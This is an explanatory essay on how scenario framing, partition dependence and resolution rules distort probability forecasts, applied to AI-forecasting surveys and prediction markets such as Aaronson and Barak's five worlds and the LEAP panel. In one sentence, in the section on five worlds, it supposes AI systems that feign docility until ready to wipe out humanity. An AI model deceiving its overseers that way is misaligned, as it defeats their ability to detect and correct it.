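Suppose exactly one of three scenarios must come true, and each has a support of 1. A person judging one scenario merges the other two into "not this one", which may have a support of only 1.5 instead of 2. Each scenario then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and the three probabilities add up to 1.2. With only two scenarios, the probabilities add up to exactly 1 because both fractions use the same two supports.

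Tversky and Koehler found that people gave natural causes of death a higher total probability when they judged the causes separately. People who judged the chance that an American had died of natural causes gave 58 per cent on average. Those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave averages of 22, 18 and 33 per cent, a total of 73 per cent.

Doctors show the same pattern in their own field. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving it, survival for between one and ten years, or survival for longer. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, a total of 164. Redelmeier and colleagues also gave the case to medical students, asking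 half about survival in hospital and half about death there. Their answers were 78 and 21 per cent, a total of 99. So people exaggerate the probability of the outcome they are asked about when it has several unnamed alternatives, but not when it has only one obvious alternative.

Forbidding totals above 100 per cent in a survey hides the effect more than it removes it. Redelmeier and colleagues told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford that a young woman with abdominal pain had exactly one condition, so their probabilities had to add up to 100 per cent. Doctors whose list named two diagnoses gave 50 per cent to "none of the above". Doctors whose list named three more gave 69 per cent to those three and "none of the above" combined. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31 per cent from doctors with the short list and 16 per cent from those with the longer one. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*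 (2003), experienced auditors at large accounting firms judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely when it was divided into four parts.

### When experts imagine scenarios

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to judge the probabilities of various futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. They then imagined in detail more specific scenarios that could lead to each future, and judged the probabilities again. Their probabilities added up to roughly 1 before the exercise and well above 1 afterwards, because they had found reasons to raise the chances of many futures without finding matching reasons to lower others.

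Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and expect exceptions. In his main study the foxes were the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises inflated their probabilities more than the hedgehogs'. This is probably because foxes can think of a way for almost anything to happen, while hedgehogs reject stories that don't fit their big idea. This is a problem for planners, who have good reason to invite foxes to scenario workshops.

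The result counts against the common practice of having a team write vivid stories and then asking the same people how likely each one is. Scenario exercises can still be useful in other ways. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of one future may well benefit from spending a day on the others, and the problem does not arise for a planning team that never assigns probabilities.

### The pull towards equal shares

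People who know nothing about a set of possibilities have some reason to treat them as equally likely, but people who know something also seem to start from equal shares and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found this in five studies, for both separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity. The effect is called partition dependence because the equal share depends on how the question divides, or partitions, the possibilities. They concluded that the earlier explanations of the fault-tree result could not fully account for it.

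Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, modelled such a judgement as a mixture of the evidence for an event and a prior belief that all the listed possibilities are equally likely. A simple version is

stated probability = (1 − w) × p + w × k/n,

where p is what the forecaster would say without the list, n is the number of categories, k is how many of them make up the event, and w is how far the forecaster moves towards equal shares.

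Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will more than double economic growth by 2035, and that w is 0.3. If "growth more than doubles" is one of three scenarios, the stated probability is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.17. If it is one of five, the stated probability is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 1/5 = 0.13. If the list of three is changed by splitting this scenario into "doubles or triples" and "more than triples", the two together take up two places out of four and get 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.22. The forecaster has learned nothing new, and the answers add up to 100 per cent each time, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. If w were also 0.3 in the survey by Karger and colleagues, the 14 per cent that economists gave the rapid scenario would correspond to a belief of about 6 per cent, though nobody has measured w for that question.

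A change in a question's grammar can suggest a different partition. In experiments that Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003, some people judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Across three questions of this type, 49 per cent of answers to the second wording were exactly the equal share, such as one in seven, compared with 19 per cent of answers to the first. The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, they gave a job candidate a median chance of 40 per cent when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23 per cent when it suggested one for each candidate.

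Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in Judgement Under Uncertainty*. They found the effect again in most cases, including the job candidate, but it was weaker. They found no consistent support for it in one of the three questions like the Sunday one, or in an experiment where people chose between a safer and a riskier option with a chance of a real reward. In the original version of that experiment, 23 per cent took the riskier option under one wording and 11 per cent under the other.

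The bias also appeared in experimental markets, where traders could profit from mispriced events. For *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field* (2013), Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues had people trade contracts on outcomes such as basketball and World Cup results. Each contract paid out if a number fell within a given range. A range cost more in total when two contracts covered it than when one did. The researchers also found prices consistent with the same bias in existing markets for economic statistics and horse races, though they acknowledged that other theories might explain any one of these results alone.

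The experimental markets probably kept the bias because the traders saw only one version of the list. Someone who could trade in both would have bought the range where it was listed as one item and sold it where it was split into several. People who answer a survey about AI scenarios also see only one list, and they don't lose money if they are wrong.

### Bins and wording in real surveys

The problem remains when numerical bins replace stories, as a survey of American households in November 2020 shows. In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) asked the same people about inflation over the next twelve months in two ways. One question had ten fixed bins, five for rising prices and five for falling prices. The other let people choose their own low, medium and high inflation rates and divide 100 points among them. Boctor and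 colleagues call these rates "scenarios", although each is a single number without a story.

People gave falling prices a probability of up to 33.5 per cent when they used the bins, but 1.3 per cent when they gave their own numbers. About 29 per cent of respondents put some probability in every bin, including the one for a fall in prices of 12 per cent or more, which had last happened in 1921. Half the bins were for falling prices, so an equal share for each bin would have given falling prices 50 per cent. If people really believed 1.3 per cent, the bins moved their answers about two-thirds of the way from there to 50 per cent. This estimate is crude because Boctor and colleagues suspect that some respondents confused deflation with inflation.

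The respondents were not simply being irrational, because a bin for a 12 per cent fall in prices might suggest that someone knowledgeable considers such a fall possible. But the survey's designer may have included that bin only to make the scale symmetrical, in which case the answers are influenced by a hint that the designer did not intend.

The bins also lowered the average forecast. After an adjustment for extreme answers, mean expected inflation was 2.5 per cent with the bins, 4.1 per cent with people's own three numbers, and 3.6 per cent when they gave just one. Inflation was actually 6.9 per cent. One year is not enough to tell which method is better, and people's own numbers also had a weakness, since 26 per cent of respondents in effect gave a single inflation rate and treated it as certain. People who have to invent the categories may leave out possibilities that don't come to mind,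 much as people overlooked the missing branches of the fault tree. The two methods agreed more closely on unemployment, perhaps because the bins covered more of what people had in mind.

Surveys of AI researchers show how far wording can move a forecast. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061 and every occupation by 2138. When the group surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the dates were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart.

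Support theory offers one explanation. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. This may have given more support to "not yet". The two questions differ in other ways, so the surveys do not isolate the cause. The surveys also found a gap when the event was identical. Researchers asked for the probability of an event by certain years implied later dates than those asked for the year by which it would reach a certain probability. Researchers might well give different dates today, but the dates from either version, quoted alone, reflected how the question was asked as well as what the researchers believed.

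### What helps

Training in statistics makes people less likely to commit the conjunction fallacy. On one version of the Linda problem, 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed it, compared with 82 per cent of undergraduates. Professional experience seems to help less. When Tversky and Kahneman gave practising physicians similar problems about symptoms, on average 91 per cent of them made the error. Fox and Clemen found that knowing the subject weakens the tendency to lean towards equal probabilities, but that leading experts in decision analysis still show it. These findings are only modestly reassuring for long-range forecasts of a new technology, because nobody knows the subject well.

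It also helps to ask about one scenario at a time and describe the alternatives as fully as the scenario itself, since people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 100 per cent. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors unpack alternatives in this way. But an equal split between two answers gives each one half, so this format may inflate the probability of an unlikely scenario even more than a list of five would. Respondents could instead give a lower and an upper probability, but *Partition Priming in Judgments of Imprecise Probabilities* reports that such ranges also depend on how the outcomes are divided.

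For a numerical quantity, Clemen and Ulu's model suggests finding the probability of a band by subtracting one answer from another. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30 per cent chance that fewer than a fifth of shops will use AI, and a 60 per cent chance that fewer than two-fifths will. If separate yes-or-no questions pull each answer 0.3 of the way towards one half, the forecaster will say 36 and 57 per cent. Subtracting gives the band between a fifth and two-fifths a probability of 21 per cent. This is lower than the 30 per cent the forecaster believes, but the pull towards one half has cancelled out, and every other middle band shrinks by the same factor. The middle bands therefore keep their correct proportions to one another, though the lowest and highest bands do not.

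Another option is to give people different lists at random and average their answers. This works well only if some lists push the probability up and others push it down. In the economic growth example, the three lists gave 17, 13 and 22 per cent. Their average of about 17 is still far from the forecaster's belief of 10, because all three equal shares were above it. The differences between the answers are more useful than the average. Moving from three categories to five changed the equal share by 1/3 − 1/5 ≈ 0.133 and the answer by 0.04, so w is 0.04/0.133 = 0.3, and the first answer then gives p = (0.17 − 0.10)/0.7 = 0.10. In a real survey, w would vary between respondents and might change with the list, so the correction would be rougher. But the survey would at least show how much of a published probability came from the number of scenarios.

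## How can anyone tell which scenario came true?

A forecaster who gives a scenario a 30 per cent chance can judge that figure only if someone later decides whether the scenario happened. Forecasters call the rule or judgement that settles this the question's resolution. Such a rule is easy to write for rainfall measured by a gauge, but much harder for a scenario with a dozen parts, because some may come true while others do not.

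### Five worlds

In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, Algorithmica, Heuristica, Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, which differ in how hard certain mathematical problems are. In Algorithmica, a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solution it can quickly check, so very little encryption is safe. In Cryptomania, two strangers can agree on a secret code over a line that anyone can tap. Each world corresponds to a mathematical conjecture that rules out the others. Which world we live in is a mathematical fact that nothing people do will change, even if nobody can yet prove which it is.

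In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak borrowed the form for the future of AI. In AI-Fizzle, progress soon stalls and AI disappoints people much as nuclear power did, though it still raises productivity. In Futurama, AI starts a revolution as large as the industrial one, remains a tool, and does much more good than harm. AI-Dystopia has similar technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, many people lose their jobs, and a tiny elite grows rich. In the last two worlds, AI no longer needs people to improve. In Singularia it treats us as a benevolent god would, and in Paperclipalypse it wipes us out through hostility or indifference.

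Aaronson and Barak explained that their worlds, unlike Impagliazzo's, do not exclude one another, because AI's impact depends on discoveries, laws and social choices as well as on mathematics. They picked extreme cases without trying to cover everything, and they gave no probabilities. They warned that we might get a mixture of worlds or move from one to another. They also thought that some people might call a future Futurama while others called the same future AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked which world included all of us becoming cyborgs, Aaronson replied that it was probably Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg "heaven, hell, or neither".

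The answer can also depend on when someone judges. In some versions of Paperclipalypse, the AI systems pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to act, so a judge who looked before then would conclude that Futurama had come true.

### From an essay to a price

None of this matters much if the list is only meant to clarify a debate, but forecasting sites soon began treating it as a question with one right answer. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks users for probabilities. On Manifold, people trade contracts with play money, and the price of a contract serves as the probability. Two of its markets cover the five worlds. *Which AI future will we get?* will be judged by its creator, and *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* by the site's moderators.

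| | Question for 2050 | Market for 2150, creator judges (May 2025) | Market for 2150, moderators judge (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 29.9% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 26.3% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 18.3% | 19% | 38% |
| AI-Fizzle | 25.5% together with Paperclipalypse | 6% | 10% |
| Paperclipalypse | 25.5% together with AI-Fizzle | 30% | 7% |
| People taking part | 245 | 69 | 77 |

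The two markets use the same five labels and the same year, yet Paperclipalypse, the scenario in which humans go extinct, has a price of 30 per cent in one and 7 per cent in the other. The prices were recorded seven months apart, so opinion may have shifted in between. But Singularia and Paperclipalypse add up to 49 per cent in the first market and 45 per cent in the second, so traders in both gave about the same chance to AI that no longer needs us, and differed over how it would treat us.

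In a busy market with an early pay-out, traders would soon remove such a gap. If both prices held on the same day, a trader could bet on extinction for 7 in one market and against it for 70 in the other, spending 77 in total. The trader would be due 100 whatever happened, as long as both markets had the same result. That 30 per cent gain would take about 125 years to arrive, a return of roughly 0.2 per cent a year, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be alive to collect it. One trader noticed the duplication and mentioned it for anyone who "cares about arbitrage in 120 years".

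Both markets are also thinly traded. The one with extinction at 30 per cent had a trading volume of about 5,800 units of play money. The other had about 9,900, and a single trader had put 2,000 on one answer. *Which AI future will we get?* is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, as its creator admits.

The rules for choosing a winner add further problems. If no world fits, the creator will choose the closest one, using the market's prices as a guide unless they look mistaken or manipulated. This gives traders a reason to predict one another's opinions instead of the future. The creator may also split the pay-out between several worlds, which allows for a mixed outcome but makes prices harder to interpret. A price of 36 for Futurama could reflect a 36 per cent chance that Futurama wins outright, or near certainty that it will receive 36 per cent of a divided pay-out.

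Traders have also raised cases that the five labels do not settle. One asked whether AI-Fizzle would win if a world war stopped the research. Another asked what would happen if there were several AI gods and only some were benevolent. A third asked how to tell AI-Fizzle from AI-Dystopia if automation makes the rich richer but AI plays only a background part. Manifold's moderators will have to decide such questions in 2150 based on their opinion.

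### Slow, moderate or rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute took much more care over resolution. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The first included three scenarios for the end of 2030, much like those the institute later gave to economists.

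The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts if some AI system has it at a reasonable cost and is about as reliable as professionals in that work. The table gives the scenarios' main contents.

| Ability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Automated laboratories make fast but incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
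| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels a publisher could release after ordinary editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere a person can | Such cars exist | They are 99.9% safer than human drivers, and can go off-road |
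| Housework | Robots load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do it in any American home, as fast as most people | Robots do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Panelists who expected uneven progress had to pick the scenario that fitted best "in sum", as in the later survey of economists. In December 2030, the institute will ask its panel, or a similar one, which scenario best matches progress up to then. Forecasters in 2025 had to predict what share of that panel would choose each scenario. On average, the experts predicted 23 per cent for rapid and 28 per cent for slow, which leaves 49 per cent for moderate.

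This rule has an advantage over the five worlds, because a vote in 2030 will produce a result even if the outcome is mixed. But the vote will record only the panel's opinions, and the institute at first reported the forecasts as if they were about AI.

### What did the 23 per cent mean?

One of three criticisms that Yarrow Bouchard (2025) made in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* was that the institute had dropped the words "best matching" from its announcement. The announcement gave a 23 per cent chance to a rapid scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, beats every software engineer and develops cures for cancer. But that scenario can be the best match without any particular one of these things happening. Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's first author, confirmed that a scenario can be the best match even if AI lacks some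 of the abilities it describes. The chance that everything in the scenario happens may therefore be far lower than the chance that it is the best match. Similarly, the slow scenario has to cover every future with less progress than it describes, including complete stagnation. Murphy accepted this criticism and agreed to restore the missing words.

Bouchard also pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may well give the candidate an 80 per cent chance of winning. The blogger titotal worked out what this meant for the survey and, Bouchard reports, convinced the institute that it had made an error.

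The arithmetic goes roughly as follows. Suppose an expert believes there is a 20 per cent chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, the expert thinks 80 per cent of the panel will say so. If it isn't, 10 per cent will call it rapid anyway. The expected share is then

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24.

The expert's best answer is the average, 24 per cent, if the institute penalises the square of the error, and the median, 10 per cent, if it penalises only the size of the error. Neither is the 20 per cent that the expert believes. Some respondents probably gave a simple probability instead, as the institute's own reporting had done, so the published average may combine answers to different questions.

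The difference matters most when the outcome is mixed. Suppose one expert is sure that AI will advance unevenly and that 23 per cent of the panel will therefore choose "rapid". Another expects a clear result, with a 23 per cent chance that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 77 per cent chance that nobody does. If the institute scores forecasts by squared error, both should answer 23 per cent, even though the first expert thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote and the second gives it a 23 per cent chance.

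By early December 2025 the institute had changed both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid". Murphy defended the question, arguing that a prediction about a vote lets the institute reward accurate forecasters and that a crowd's judgement is often better than an individual's. These are fair reasons to ask about the vote, but most readers want to know what experts expect of AI. The institute could also have asked each expert for a plain probability, even if it had no way to score the answer.

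Bouchard mainly criticized the scenarios. Bouchard thought the slow one was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It also seemed too optimistic about robots, since forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, though the comparison depends on how one reads the scenario. Respondents might take the slow scenario as the least they should expect because the list had nothing lower, so Bouchard wanted a scenario with little or no further progress. The earlier experiments on bins and fault trees make this worry reasonable, but we can't tell how large the effect was without a second version of the question.

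Murphy replied that each extra scenario makes the survey longer, and that tired respondents give worse answers. The institute had tried a version that described what AI could already do, but that also added to the burden. Other LEAP questions covered a wider range of futures. Murphy also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. So in November 2025, well-informed people could disagree about whether that scenario described something close to AGI or the present day. Since this disagreement didn't depend on any prediction, it could well recur in the 2030 vote.

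### The three scenarios in late 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to hard problems. In the moderate scenario, it improves on existing inventions without revolutionising them. The Navier–Stokes result looks much more like the rapid scenario.

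Two months later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The firm gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is well short of the moderate scenario, in which robots load the dishwasher in any American home as reliably as most people. It might fit the slow scenario, which allows for slow robots that need occasional help. The test was a simulation and left out systems built specially for robots, so it is only a rough guide to what the best robots could do.

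Suppose the institute had held its vote in December 2026. A panelist who rated progress in mathematics as rapid and progress in robotics as slow might average the two and vote for the moderate scenario. But that scenario's research is too modest and its robots are too capable, so someone who heard only that "moderate" had won would probably underestimate the mathematics and overestimate the robots.

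Another panelist could reasonably choose "rapid" because they think research matters most, or "slow" because so much of the world's work is physical. Murphy and colleagues left this weighting to the panel, much as the internet surveys of 2010 left it to their respondents. The result may therefore depend on who votes, since a panel of nurses and builders might give robots more weight. The institute has promised a panel with roughly the same mix as in 2025, when 40 per cent were computer scientists, 35 per cent worked in policy, 15 per cent in industry and 10 per cent in economics.

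Bouchard's complaint about the slow scenario so far looks right about household robots but wrong about research. It would be hard to make the scenario fit both by raising or lowering all its ability levels together. The panel does not vote until 2030, so robots have four years to catch up. If every ability reaches the rapid level by then, the panel will have no trouble deciding. A split vote would suggest that progress had been uneven, though it could also mean that panelists disagreed about the facts.

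### Questions with clearer answers

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP also asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median probability for this happening by the end of 2040 was 60 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 per cent, and a quarter gave less than 30.

This question resolves as "yes" only once the Clay institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. Five specialists would still have to decide whether any help was substantial, but they would all be judging the same piece of mathematics and wouldn't have to weigh mathematics against housework.

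Once the answer is "yes", anyone can compare the forecasters. A common method is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. An expert who said 60 per cent gets (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16, one who said 81 per cent gets about 0.04, and one who said 30 per cent gets 0.49. A single event is little evidence of skill, since events that a careful forecaster puts at 30 per cent should still happen about three times in ten. Scores over dozens of questions begin to separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

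They can also reveal errors that forecasters share. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd could not have made this comparison if forecasters had only predicted which scenario would fit best overall.

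The drawback of specific questions is that each covers very little. Forecasts on the Millennium question could not have shown that progress in robotics would lag behind progress in mathematics. Murphy makes this point in defence of the scenarios, and describes LEAP as a portfolio in which some questions give a fuller picture and others are easier to settle.

The institute asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from "technology of the month", such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to an event that changes the fate of the planet. Murphy and colleagues told them that this question, one of the institute's broadest, was too subjective to resolve, and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. The answers can still show how expert opinion changes, even if we never learn whether the experts were right. When the institute repeated the question in spring 2026, the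 average level among experts who had answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity.

The same survey used a panel vote for one question and a measurement for another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the AGI question will resolve when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists. The institute's definition includes numerical thresholds, such as outperforming a top professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, but panelists will still have to judge whether a system meets it. Another question used tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 some model would succeed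 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 3.4 hours. METR recorded a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

### When a scenario becomes a condition

Later LEAP surveys also used the scenarios for conditional forecasts, in which forecasters assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 and then predict something else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress was slow, and $70 billion if it was rapid. The tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about health, wealth and happiness. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow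 progress, and 500,000 after rapid progress.

Officials already collect data on these outcomes, but we can't tell which forecast to check until we know whether progress was slow or rapid. If the panel's vote in December 2030 decides this, and most panelists choose "moderate", we can't test either forecast. If the FBI then reports $58 billion, halfway between the two forecasts, we can't tell whether the experts were wrong about cybercrime or right about a scenario that did not happen.

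The problem would remain even if the panel chose "rapid". That scenario includes autonomous researchers that design cures and robots that can work in any home. The panel might choose it mainly because of progress in mathematics and programming, while robots and laboratories remained well behind. An expert who had predicted 500,000 deaths, assuming the whole scenario would come true, would then be scored against a world with much less of the technology that was supposed to save lives.

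## How much of the uncertainty lies between the scenarios?

Suppose an economist could learn today which scenario the panel will choose in December 2030. Knowing this would greatly improve a forecast of economic growth only if growth differed a good deal between the scenarios and varied little within each one. Similarly, knowing the month helps someone guess the temperature much more in Oslo than in Singapore. A standard formula measures how much such knowledge would improve a forecast, and the survey by Karger and colleagues provides the figures needed to apply it to AI.

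### Dividing the variance

The variance of an uncertain quantity is its average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is in the original units and is roughly the size of a typical miss. By the law of total variance, the variance of an outcome Y is the sum of two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

Here S is the scenario, the vertical bar means "given", and E is an average weighted by probability. The first part is the within-scenario variance, which we get by averaging the variance of Y within each scenario. It is the spread that remains, on average, after we learn the scenario. The second part is the between-scenario variance, which is the variance of the scenarios' average outcomes. Learning the scenario would remove this part.

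The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They gave a probability for each scenario and forecast several economic outcomes, both overall and under each scenario. The economists' forecasts for growth in American GDP were as follows.

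| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Median forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

If we treat the medians as means, average growth across the scenarios is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.47,

and the between-scenario variance is

0.386 × (2.0 − 2.47)² + 0.474 × (2.6 − 2.47)² + 0.140 × (3.3 − 2.47)² ≈ 0.19.

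When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts, the standard deviation was 1.494 percentage points, so the total variance was 1.494² ≈ 2.23. Differences between the scenarios account for 0.19 of that, or about 8.5 per cent. Learning which scenario will occur would reduce the typical miss from about 1.49 points to 1.43.

The published between-scenario share is even smaller, at 5.1 per cent, with the other 94.9 per cent within scenarios. Respondents gave low and high forecasts, as well as a middle one, only for growth overall and for growth after rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each set of answers, then worked out what the two distributions implied for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Combining those scenarios removes the difference between their growth forecasts of 2.0 and 2.6 per cent. If the hand calculation combines them too, average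 growth without rapid progress is 2.33 per cent, and the between-scenario variance is 0.14 × 0.86 × (3.3 − 2.33)² ≈ 0.11, which is also about 5.1 per cent of the total. Combining the two scenarios therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between the published share and the original hand calculation.

The economists' other forecasts gave similar results.

| Outcome | Between-scenario share, 2030 | Between-scenario share, 2050 |
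|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Median household income | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 6.1% | 1.9% |

Some of these figures are probably too low, again because two scenarios share one distribution. For household income, a hand calculation with all three scenarios gives shares of 1.6 per cent in 2030 and 2.7 per cent in 2050, which are still tiny.

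The scenario also made little difference to which occupations economists expected to grow. Each respondent ranked ten of 43 groups of occupations by how employment would change between 2025 and 2030, both overall and assuming rapid progress. In both cases, economists tended to expect growth for care workers and health professionals and decline for clerks and assemblers. They were slightly more pessimistic about most occupations when assuming rapid progress, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. With 69 economists ranking ten groups each, only about 16 ranked any one group, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate change. Still, the forecasts differed much more between occupations than between scenarios.

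### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

The pooled variance combines each economist's own uncertainty with the disagreement between economists. Karger and colleagues applied the law again to separate them, which gives four parts. These are their shares of the pooled variance for growth in 2025–2029.

| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
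| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will come true | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, so it would remain even if they all agreed. They disagree mainly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. This disagreement grows with time. For the share of adults in the labour force, it accounts for 11.6 per cent of the variance in 2030 and 39.7 per cent in 2050.

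The figure of 0.3 per cent does not mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. But such differences affect the forecast for growth only as far as growth depends on the scenario. In symbols, if p is the probability that an economist gives to rapid progress, this part of the variance is

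Var(p) × (average growth with rapid progress − average growth without it)².

The difference in growth is about 0.97 points, and its square is about 0.94. If half the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it would not come, Var(p) would be 0.25, its maximum, and this part would be 0.25 × 0.94 ≈ 0.24. The actual disagreement about growth within a scenario was larger, at 0.161 × 2.23 ≈ 0.36.

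The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion from published forecasts. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote, in a line that Karger and colleagues quote. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts and their assumptions, with estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is 0.07, assumes that AI will affect 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in whose model growth reaches 18 per cent a year, assume that machines will be able to do every task within twenty years. Forecasters whose assumptions about AI differ this much could agree on all the economics and still publish very different numbers.

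But the assumptions in the table are about economics as well as AI. Acemoglu gets 4.6 per cent by multiplying the 20 per cent of tasks that AI could help with by the 23 per cent of those that firms could profitably automate within the decade. The first figure is a judgement about the technology, but the second depends on wages, prices and the cost of installing new systems. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula but read the evidence differently, and got a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. They disagree with him about both AI and economics.

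Other writers differ on what causes the divide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes it largely to economics, because many economists expect bottlenecks to hold back growth. For example, if AI could design a new drug in an afternoon, a company would still have to wait for clinical trials. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* identifies three questions behind the divide. The first is which jobs AI can automate, and this is closer to Cunningham's view.

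Cunningham and Karger et al. may both be right, because they studied different people. Karger et al. illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 8 and 6 per cent after rapid progress, but only 2.0 and 2.4 per cent otherwise. One gives rapid progress a probability of 40 per cent and the other 10 per cent. In this example, 89 per cent of the variance lies between the scenarios. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are contributes 11 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for disagreement about growth within them. People who believe that AI could multiply growth have good reason to argue mainly about AI. Most of the economists in the survey did not believe this, so their differences over AI hardly affected their growth forecasts.

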